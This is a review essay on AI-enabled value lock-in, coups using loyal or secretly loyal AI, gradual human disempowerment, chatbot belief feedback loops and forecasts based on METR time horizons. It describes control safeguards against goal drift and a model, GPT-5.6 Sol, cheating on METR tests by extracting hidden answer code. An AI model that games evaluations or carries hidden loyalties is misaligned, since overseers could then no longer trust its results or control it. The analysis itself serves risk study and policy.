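| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and copies survive an accident or assassination |
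| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant group could adopt each invention first, until few were left to make |
| Coups and revolts | Soldiers overthrow a ruler or refuse to defend one | Loyal AI could do the work of soldiers and officials |

Death from old age may do little to limit how long dictators rule. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Longer lives would therefore do little for a dictator who could not also prevent coups, revolts and defeats. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Both can be true, because a party can keep power while a new leader changes what it stands for.

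Preventing revolts could require surveillance. In the most extreme version, every person would have a separate AI system watching them all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to that of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly six times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years, the surveillance would cost about $117 trillion a year at the slow rate, which is still unaffordable, or $2.3 trillion at the fast rate, which is about 2% of current world output.

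A dominant institution could probably manage with much less. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. If its AI supporters were truly loyal, it could even let citizens speak freely, because no speech could turn its army against it. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity. A single hack might do more damage if power were concentrated in one set of systems.

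### Whether the values would stay fixed

Faithful pursuit is the weakest part of the argument, because an AI system has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its goals. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent a system from changing its goals as a result of correct reasoning.

If an AI's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance in a formula that scored possible outcomes, it could learn new facts without changing its goals. An institution trying to preserve those goals would only have to protect the formula. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Today's language models look more like people in this respect, because the same weights contain both what a model knows and what it tends to aim for. Engineers might one day build systems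 with separable goals, but we can't assume they will.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe safeguards that could work even if individual systems drifted:

- The institution regularly resets AI systems to a state it has already tested.
- For an important decision, it starts up several copies of the original system, gives each the evidence in a different order and takes a majority vote.
- When a system has to think about a subject for a long time, copies that have thought about it much less must approve its conclusions.
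- Other systems inspect its internal workings for signs that its goals have changed.

A vote among copies of an AI removes random drift, but it wouldn't catch a change caused by an argument that persuaded every copy. Having less experienced copies check the others is meant to solve this, but they can't easily tell corruption from learning. Similarly, a judge from 1750 who reviewed a modern ruling on slavery or marriage might well conclude that something had gone wrong with the modern judge.

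Finnveden and colleagues accept that whether a change counts as drift or learning depends on the institution's original goal. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, stop all philosophy, or stop technological progress. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Stagnation is risky even for the rulers, since a society that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

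This makes lock-in more plausible for some values than for others. A rigid regime that wanted to preserve its rules and cared little about growth or truth could use all of these safeguards, but a society that valued open inquiry could not use them all, and its values might change for reasons it would approve of. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover, institutions that value open inquiry might converge on the same values wherever they started. Finnveden and colleagues say that their claim about a wide variety of values would then be false for such institutions.

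### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson raises related doubts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on Overcoming Bias. The book connects lock-in with the potential immortality of AI. Hanson replies that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software could in principle last forever too, but in practice it decays.

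These examples do less to weaken the fuller argument that Finnveden and colleagues published a year later. A city changes partly because new people replace the old ones, and software decays largely because people alter it or the systems around it. An institution that controlled its own hardware and kept restarting the same tested minds could avoid much of this change and decay, although it would again have to keep its surroundings fairly stable.

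Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world. Immortal beings could compete forever, and biologists until recently thought of bacteria as immortal competitors. The only scenario he finds in the book that could produce a single ruling power is "foom", in which one AI system improves so fast that it soon surpasses all of humanity. He has long been sceptical of that scenario.

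This is a strong objection to treating lock-in as probable. Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume that an institution has become dominant and then ask whether it could stay dominant. That assumption doesn't depend on rapid AI self-improvement, since powerful countries could also create such an institution by agreement. But a case that lock-in is likely, and not just feasible, has to explain how an institution would become dominant, and nobody has yet shown that the feedback in AI research is strong enough to put one group far ahead of the rest.

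Even an institution that ruled the whole planet might eventually face a rival from elsewhere. Hanson expects an Earth-based civilisation to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word. Finnveden and colleagues also expect this and estimate a similar delay. Lock-in that ended this way would not be permanent in the strict sense, but a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

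Competition on Earth would matter much sooner. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. If one country used AI to lock in its institutions while others stayed free, its people could make the same comparison, and the country might also fall behind if it restricted research. The case for lasting lock-in is therefore much weaker for one country than for the whole world.

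### MacAskill's mechanisms

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues against the view that, short of extinction, the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. He compares history, which has so far been in constant flux, to a roulette wheel on which the ball moves unpredictably before settling into one slot. He thinks advanced AI could end this flux by giving people more control over the future and removing many of the events that now disrupt their plans.

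In MacAskill's central example, a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the text, then builds the army and police from AI systems that obey it. It keeps copies of this AGI in many places and occasionally reloads the original to check that the working versions haven't drifted. MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court disagreed about the US Constitution.

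Values could also be locked in without a written text. A ruler could live indefinitely, or be replaced by exact imitations. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled every post in the Politburo and the security services with copies of himself. People might also choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they create, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs. A dictator who designed the population would not need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime.

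Lock-in could happen without a dictator. MacAskill considers a world in which defending territory is far easier than attacking it, as might be true between star systems. Whichever groups claimed the stars first could then keep them indefinitely, and the rules for sharing them out would shape the distribution of power for as long as civilisation lasted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse also describe treaties that AI systems would enforce on both sides. Such a treaty could keep two governments bound even after both had come to regret it.

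Rulers might not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for 40 after that. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether the government lasts depends on how quickly its risk of failure declines. If each stage carries a 10% risk and lasts twice as long as the one before, the government has a 17% chance of completing 17 stages, which would take about 1.3 million years. Its chance of survival keeps shrinking toward zero with further stages. But if the risk starts at 10% and also halves at each stage, the government has an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely.

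MacAskill thinks people may already be able to begin such a process, because AGI could arrive within the next few years or decades. That seems possible but hard to establish in advance. Many governments have felt secure for 10 years and then fallen within the next 20, and the first stages would have to succeed while most soldiers and officials were still human.

Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either very good or very bad, with equal chances. If events this century moved the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%, the variance would fall by a third. An informed observer predicting the outcome in 2100 would then be wrong about one time in five, compared with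 half the time today.

The estimate is therefore not a one-in-three chance of lock-in. It is also MacAskill's personal judgement. He gives reasons for it, such as the strong incentive rulers would have to protect themselves during rapid change, but he doesn't calculate the figure from them. Someone who shared Hanson's doubts about stable values could accept most of these reasons and still arrive at a much lower number.

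### How power could become concentrated

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB helped lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, but the leaders gave up within three days, partly because their forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a dictator with automated soldiers, police and officials would not face this risk, because the machines would follow orders that people might refuse.

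*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone could use such systems to seize power and identifies three dangers. A head of government could obtain AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone at an AI company could train systems to have a secret loyalty that goes undetected as governments and armies adopt them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

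A secret loyalty would resemble the hidden objective that a misaligned model might pass to its successors, except that a person would have chosen it. Inspecting the training process could therefore protect against both. The other two dangers require ordinary constitutional precautions, such as requiring several branches of government to approve military orders and buying AI from more than one company. These precautions would be far easier to adopt before armed forces automate much of their work.

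A coup would still need people, because software can't arrest anyone or hold a building. The danger will grow as robots and drones take over such jobs. Outsiders could then pose a threat too, because a successful cyberattack on an automated army would disable the defence and give the attacker control of the army.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup by people would make a takeover by AI more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems then handed over the power, that would be evidence of good alignment, but it would come too late for the plotters to correct a mistake safely.

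Economic growth could also concentrate power without a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which an economy's size at time t is e^(tⁿ). If n is 1, growth is exponential, and a country one unit of time ahead of a rival on the same path always has an economy 2.7 times as large. If n is 2, the growth rate itself rises, and the same head start makes the leader's economy 20 times as large when the rival is at t = 1 and about 150 times as large when the rival is at t = 2.

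But this result assumes that the rival's delay stays the same. If the rival halved its delay between t = 1 and t = 2 by copying the leader, the ratio would fall from 20 to about 9.5. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that AI developers have been copying one another quickly. A leader could try to stop rivals from catching up by keeping its best models secret or by buying up scarce minerals, chips and sites for power stations. Whether a lead compounds may therefore depend more on secrecy and trade policy than on the growth rate.

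An expert group convened by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, included concentration of power among ten priority risks in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*.

### A forecast of democratic backsliding

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considered a more ordinary kind of political change. It estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

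"Largest democracies" here loosely means the eight countries among the world's ten largest economies that are not already authoritarian. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies with larger populations than most of these eight. The forecast is about how many of the top ten economies will be authoritarian. Two are now, China and Russia. The median expert gives a 25% chance that at least four will be by 2040 and a 5% chance that at least five will be. If the forecast uses the 2040 ranking, the number could also rise because an authoritarian country grew into the top ten, without any democracy failing.

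The forecast uses the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company. The index has four classes: full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes (Our World in Data, 2025). A flawed democracy would count only if it fell past the hybrid class and became an authoritarian regime, so 25% is a high probability for two such large changes in 14 years. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expects the number to stay at about two. Experts who gave higher figures for the rapid case argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

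Recent evidence is mixed. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) finds that democracy stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline, with the United States as a clear exception. Democracy Without Borders reports two more negative assessments. Freedom House recorded a twentieth consecutive year of declining freedom, and the V-Dem Institute found that democracy had fallen back to about its 1978 level.

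The EIU also finds that full democracies and authoritarian states are extremely stable, and that most change occurs among the regimes in between. This suggests that a country that became authoritarian might stay so for a long time even without advanced AI. But the index covers only 19 years, and several dictatorships that lasted longer, including those of Spain and Portugal, eventually became democracies. Two new authoritarian states would be a disaster for their citizens and might make a global concentration of power more likely, but they would not amount to lock-in, because the remaining democracies would still compete with them and offer an example.

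### Whether lock-in could be good

Most people would like some things to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some stability may even be needed to prevent worse values from being locked in later. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox.

Constitutions can already entrench values. Since 1949, Germany's Basic Law has forbidden any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy. Its drafters had seen a dictator come to power partly by legal means. The US Constitution has helped liberal values last for more than two centuries. MacAskill suggests that its framers could influence the very distant future if the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions.

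The US Constitution also shows how founders can go wrong. Its original text barred any amendment before 1808 that would have allowed Congress to ban the import of enslaved people. That clause expired, and later generations abolished slavery through a civil war and an amendment. An AGI that faithfully enforced the framers' intentions would have opposed abolition during at least part of that struggle. If it had reloaded a copy of Madison's mind to settle the matter, it would have been consulting a man who owned slaves.

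Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing institutions that only approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. This is much better than preserving particular rules, but the founders would still decide who could vote and what counted as reflection. In 1787, most adults in the United States could not vote. If that electoral system had been perfectly stable, only existing voters could have decided to extend the vote to others.

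Later approval also could not prove that the founders had chosen well. Today, people can judge a government partly by whether its citizens support it when they are free to object. That test fails if the government designed its citizens' preferences, since they would approve of almost anything. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't share their parents' views, and that well-meaning people who could choose their children's values would remove this source of change.

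Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend perhaps centuries deciding what to do with its future. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to protect such a period, by limiting competition between countries and cultures, could also impose its own values. He doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, and suspects that many supporters of regulation really want to preserve the values they already hold. His warning is persuasive, but unrestricted competition isn't a safe alternative, because it might also end with one winner.

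Arrangements that expire would avoid part of this problem. Two rival powers could have AI systems enforce a ban on a class of weapons for 20 years, after which it would end unless both governments renewed it. MacAskill likewise thinks countries might want AI-enforced treaties that don't last indefinitely. A temporary ban might lapse at a dangerous moment, but a later government could correct mistakes in the ban without defeating the systems that enforced it.

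## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose their influence over the future without anyone intending it, if companies, governments and individuals handed work and decisions to AI one step at a time, with a sensible reason for each step. A coup or a permanent constitution, by contrast, needs someone who wants to hold power.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

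In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged videos and propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, so regional conflicts grow into wars.

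Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and money. Her reply better explains how a collapse could become global than why it would be permanent.

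The loss of human influence can become irreversible before an obvious event such as a cyberattack. Suppose a country needs at least 30% of its present electrical engineers to rebuild its grid without AI, and it loses 5% of those remaining each year without training replacements. It would fall below the minimum in the 24th year, while the grid was still working normally. If nobody was left to teach new engineers, the country would be unable to recover from a blackout ten years later.

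### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence without a triggering event, while institutions kept running and the economy grew. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.

People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also just by taking part. A company pays wages because it needs workers, and the workers spend those wages on what other companies sell. In the United States, labour's share of national output has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this has given governments reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders.

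Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread, so a belief that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could weaken this limit. In early 2023, a volatile, sometimes hostile character calling itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

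AI could replace people without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to a rival that uses AI to decide faster, and a government may fear falling behind a neighbour with an automated army. Students and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people less competitive before AI can do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a short path to absolute disempowerment, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford to live. No single developer or system causes this outcome, so preventing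 it would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

People can normally use one institution to correct another, as when voters demand rules for companies, but the influence institutions have on each other can also spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise spend their profits lobbying for lighter regulation, automate more work as a result, and earn more to spend on lobbying. Even a successful correction can create a new weakness. If the state taxes AI companies to support citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens depend on the state for their income.

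### A state that stops relying on wages

The table illustrates how this could affect citizens' bargaining power in a hypothetical country. It divides every 100 units of government revenue among three sources, and the last row gives the revenue the government would lose if half of all workers went on strike for a year.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending | 80 | 40 | 10 |
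| Taxes on firms that need workers | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Taxes on automated firms | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Loss from the strike | 50 | 25 | 5 |

In the early stage, the government can't ignore its workers, and voters can slow the change at little economic cost by altering tax or employment law. By the middle stage, reversal is expensive. Many citizens live on payments financed by automated firms, and if automation has doubled national income, abandoning it would halve that income and remove much of the money for the payments. The country would also have to retrain people, and firms might threaten to leave. Citizens could still recover some bargaining power without giving up automation, for instance by putting shares in the automated firms into a fund they own directly.

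In the late stage, a strike hardly matters, but citizens can still vote, protest and rely on officials to enforce an election result. The change in taxes makes reversal expensive. Reversal might become impossible if the government had also automated its administration, police and army, because it could then ignore the election result and nobody could make it leave. It would have the same power as the leaders of an AI-enabled coup, even if it had automated these services only to save money.

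Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a real example of the tax effect. These countries live mainly on income such as oil revenue, which lets their rulers buy the loyalty of elites and the army while answering less to ordinary citizens. Norway, however, earns large sums from oil and gas and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily. Its example therefore suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue, but not that they would survive if the state no longer needed its workers.

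### Feedback between people and chatbots

People learn from chatbots, and developers train chatbots on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps gathering evidence and reports a current belief to the AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. The person takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, and so counts the same evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the AI, and the cycle repeats. The group locks in a false belief if

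(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Above the threshold, repetition makes confidence grow exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence never corrects the early errors. In a group of 101, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

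Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how trust changes with group size. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The researchers acknowledge in a note that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

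They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an adviser they all consulted. The people believed the adviser was an expert, but it only summarised their own views. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In a run about the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two opposing clusters but were almost identical after 200 rounds.

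The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but its design made agreement likely because everyone kept consulting the same adviser. Language models playing people may also be easier to persuade than real people.

The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. A slow change in habits would not explain this, but a new version might attract different users or make certain tasks more popular, so the timing alone can't show that the model changed anyone's mind. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't mean that users' beliefs are false. In some cases the range grew, possibly because people were finding new uses for the models.

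Fact-checking and AI systems that learn from sources other than human opinion both counteract the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether these influences are stronger than the loop. Their findings are a good reason to investigate the loop, but weak evidence that it is already locking in anyone's beliefs.

### What adoption figures leave out

Adoption figures measure how many people use AI or how much work it does, but not how well people could manage without it. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. Without AI, the company's engineers might be able to take over at a slower pace, or they might no longer understand the programs well enough to do so.

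Interruptions in access are more informative about dependence on AI. When the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, affected customers could switch to another model, do the work themselves or stop. Data on how many did each would reveal a lot about how dependent they were on those models, though a customer that switched might still depend on AI in general.

Emotional dependence is also hard to infer from usage figures. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Jedlička adds that there is no conclusive evidence that AI replaces human relationships in the long term.

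### Votes, property and past automation

People would still have their votes, which, unlike wages, don't depend on how productive they are. Many pensioners live mainly on public payments, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers, so losing economic leverage doesn't necessarily make people politically weak. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write and interpret laws that people no longer understood. Voters could prevent this by electing legislators who insisted on comprehensible laws. But the example of pensioners is less reassuring for a country where nearly everyone lives on public payments, because today's pensioners vote alongside workers whom the state needs.

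Property is another defence. If people own the automated firms, the profits go to people, and the law generally doesn't let AI systems own anything. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, over several generations. A more serious limit is that property protects only its owners. People who have no shares or land when their wages disappear have to rely on the state or charity.

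Aligned AI could also increase people's influence. Personal AI systems could read every proposed law, explain to users how it would affect them, and help millions of people organise. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their possible remedies, but they argue that aligning individual systems isn't enough, since a company's AI can serve the company faithfully while making workers unnecessary. That seems right, but honest advisers would still make it much harder for people to lose influence without noticing, and could warn them while their votes still counted. These advisers would need to be about as good as those of governments and large firms.

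The sceptics' best historical evidence is that labour kept its share of American output as tractors, electric motors and computers arrived. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, so people could move into others. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate, and AI may eventually do both. If robots stay poor at physical work, labour might keep its share again.

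Current wages can't settle this disagreement. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first stage of automation and then collapse before automation is complete. Expert ratings don't settle it either. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave inequality and unemployment caused by AI a more than 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, even with pragmatic mitigations. But a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, and that is less than 1% of what American workers earn in a year.

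### Whether people would push back

Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to resist, as they did when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise, and some writers have already gone on strike over its use. He also expects outcomes to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and welfare systems differ.

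He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, such as an intelligence explosion. If enough people believe a technological singularity is coming, they may act strongly enough to delay or prevent it.

Jedlička argues persuasively against a smooth loss of human influence that happens everywhere at once, but overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They consider regulation, taxation and redistribution and explain why each might fail, though they don't estimate how strong these corrections would be compared with the pressure to automate. History also partly supports their argument. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Later workers won more through unions and strikes, but these worked because factories needed workers, and full automation would remove that leverage.

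How much influence people lose depends on how quickly competition removes it and how quickly resistance restores it. For example, if competition removed 3% of people's influence each year and resistance restored 1%, their influence would halve in about 34 years. If resistance restored 3%, they would lose none. Nobody has measured either rate, and there is no agreed unit for influence.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the gradual loss of human influence over government after AGI. In the simulation, visible crises keep drawing money and experts away from long-term work, until institutions can no longer rebuild their ability to challenge AI decisions. They reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't predict when a real government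 would reach that point. But the simulation does include a quantity that declines and a level below which it can't recover, both of which a testable theory needs.

Jedlička's alternative is no easier to test as a whole. He says it isn't a complete predictive model, and events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. A calm decade would therefore be compatible with both views. Researchers could still test individual mechanisms. If the tax argument is right, governments whose revenue moves away from wages fastest should later invest less in education and respond less to public opinion than similar governments. If this didn't happen over a decade or more, the argument would look weak.

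### Telling dependence from delegation

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could take back control. The researchers list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open question. Direct tests of particular organisations could help answer it.

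| Test | Ordinary delegation | Harmful dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system is off for a week | Staff do the essential work more slowly | Essential work stops |
| Reviewers receive AI decisions with planted errors | They catch most of the errors | They approve nearly everything |
| Voters or owners change the goal | Results change | Results barely change |
| New staff join | They learn to do the work unaided | Nobody can teach them |
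| The organisation prices a return to human work | The cost is stable and affordable | The cost rises every year |

The concern is a system that people can't do without and whose results no longer follow their instructions. Neither condition alone would prove that people had lost influence. For example, a hospital can't function for a week without electricity, but its staff still decide whom to treat.

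Suppose a party wins an election after promising to treat welfare appeals more generously, and its government instructs the AI system that decides them to do so. More appeals should succeed within months. If they don't, and no official can explain why or decide the cases by hand, voters have lost control of that service even though they changed the government.

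## Forecasting when advanced AI arrives

People can lose influence to AI systems only if those systems can do their work, and attackers can use only the skills a model already has. How long societies have to prepare therefore depends partly on when AI acquires particular abilities, and experts' forecasts of this differ by decades. In November 2026, one research group expected AI to surpass the world's best AI researchers during 2027. That spring, the median expert on a large panel had forecast AGI for 2050.

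### Dates as distributions

A timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when AI might reach a defined milestone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He therefore considers AGI by 2027 just as likely as no AGI by 2045, a spread that his median of 2034 doesn't show on its own.

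AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, faces the same problem when it summarises thousands of answers. Its analysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of a median. In its example, surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103.

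A date also means little without its milestone. Forecasters often use one of these four:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **AGI:** AI matches people at nearly all cognitive work, by whatever test the forecaster has chosen.
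- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI):** machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

An automated coder could arrive many years before HLMI, which also includes physical work. By a loose enough definition, AGI may already have arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people might one day date AGI to about that time and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A month later, 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews asked about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than HLMI.

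### Extrapolating time horizons

The simplest method is to measure a trend and extend it. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, and it uses the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

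p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

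*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The estimate depends on where the trend starts. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

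In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. That would take about 10 months if it doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings.

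| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation and tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They cite a doubling time of about three months for the length of tasks AI can complete. At that rate, AI would complete tasks that take a person a working month by early 2027, so their forecast allows for a considerable slowdown.

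### Why the extrapolation is fragile

The starting point is uncertain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few long tasks. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table is one doubling time too late. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

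A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. In the formula, if k is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts an even wider gap for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, with 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 but 90% horizons of only hours or days.

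A model can succeed consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely hand the first group to the model if it knew which tasks were in it, but otherwise it would have to check all of the model's work.

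The main weakness is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for a new hire, not for an experienced employee who already knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

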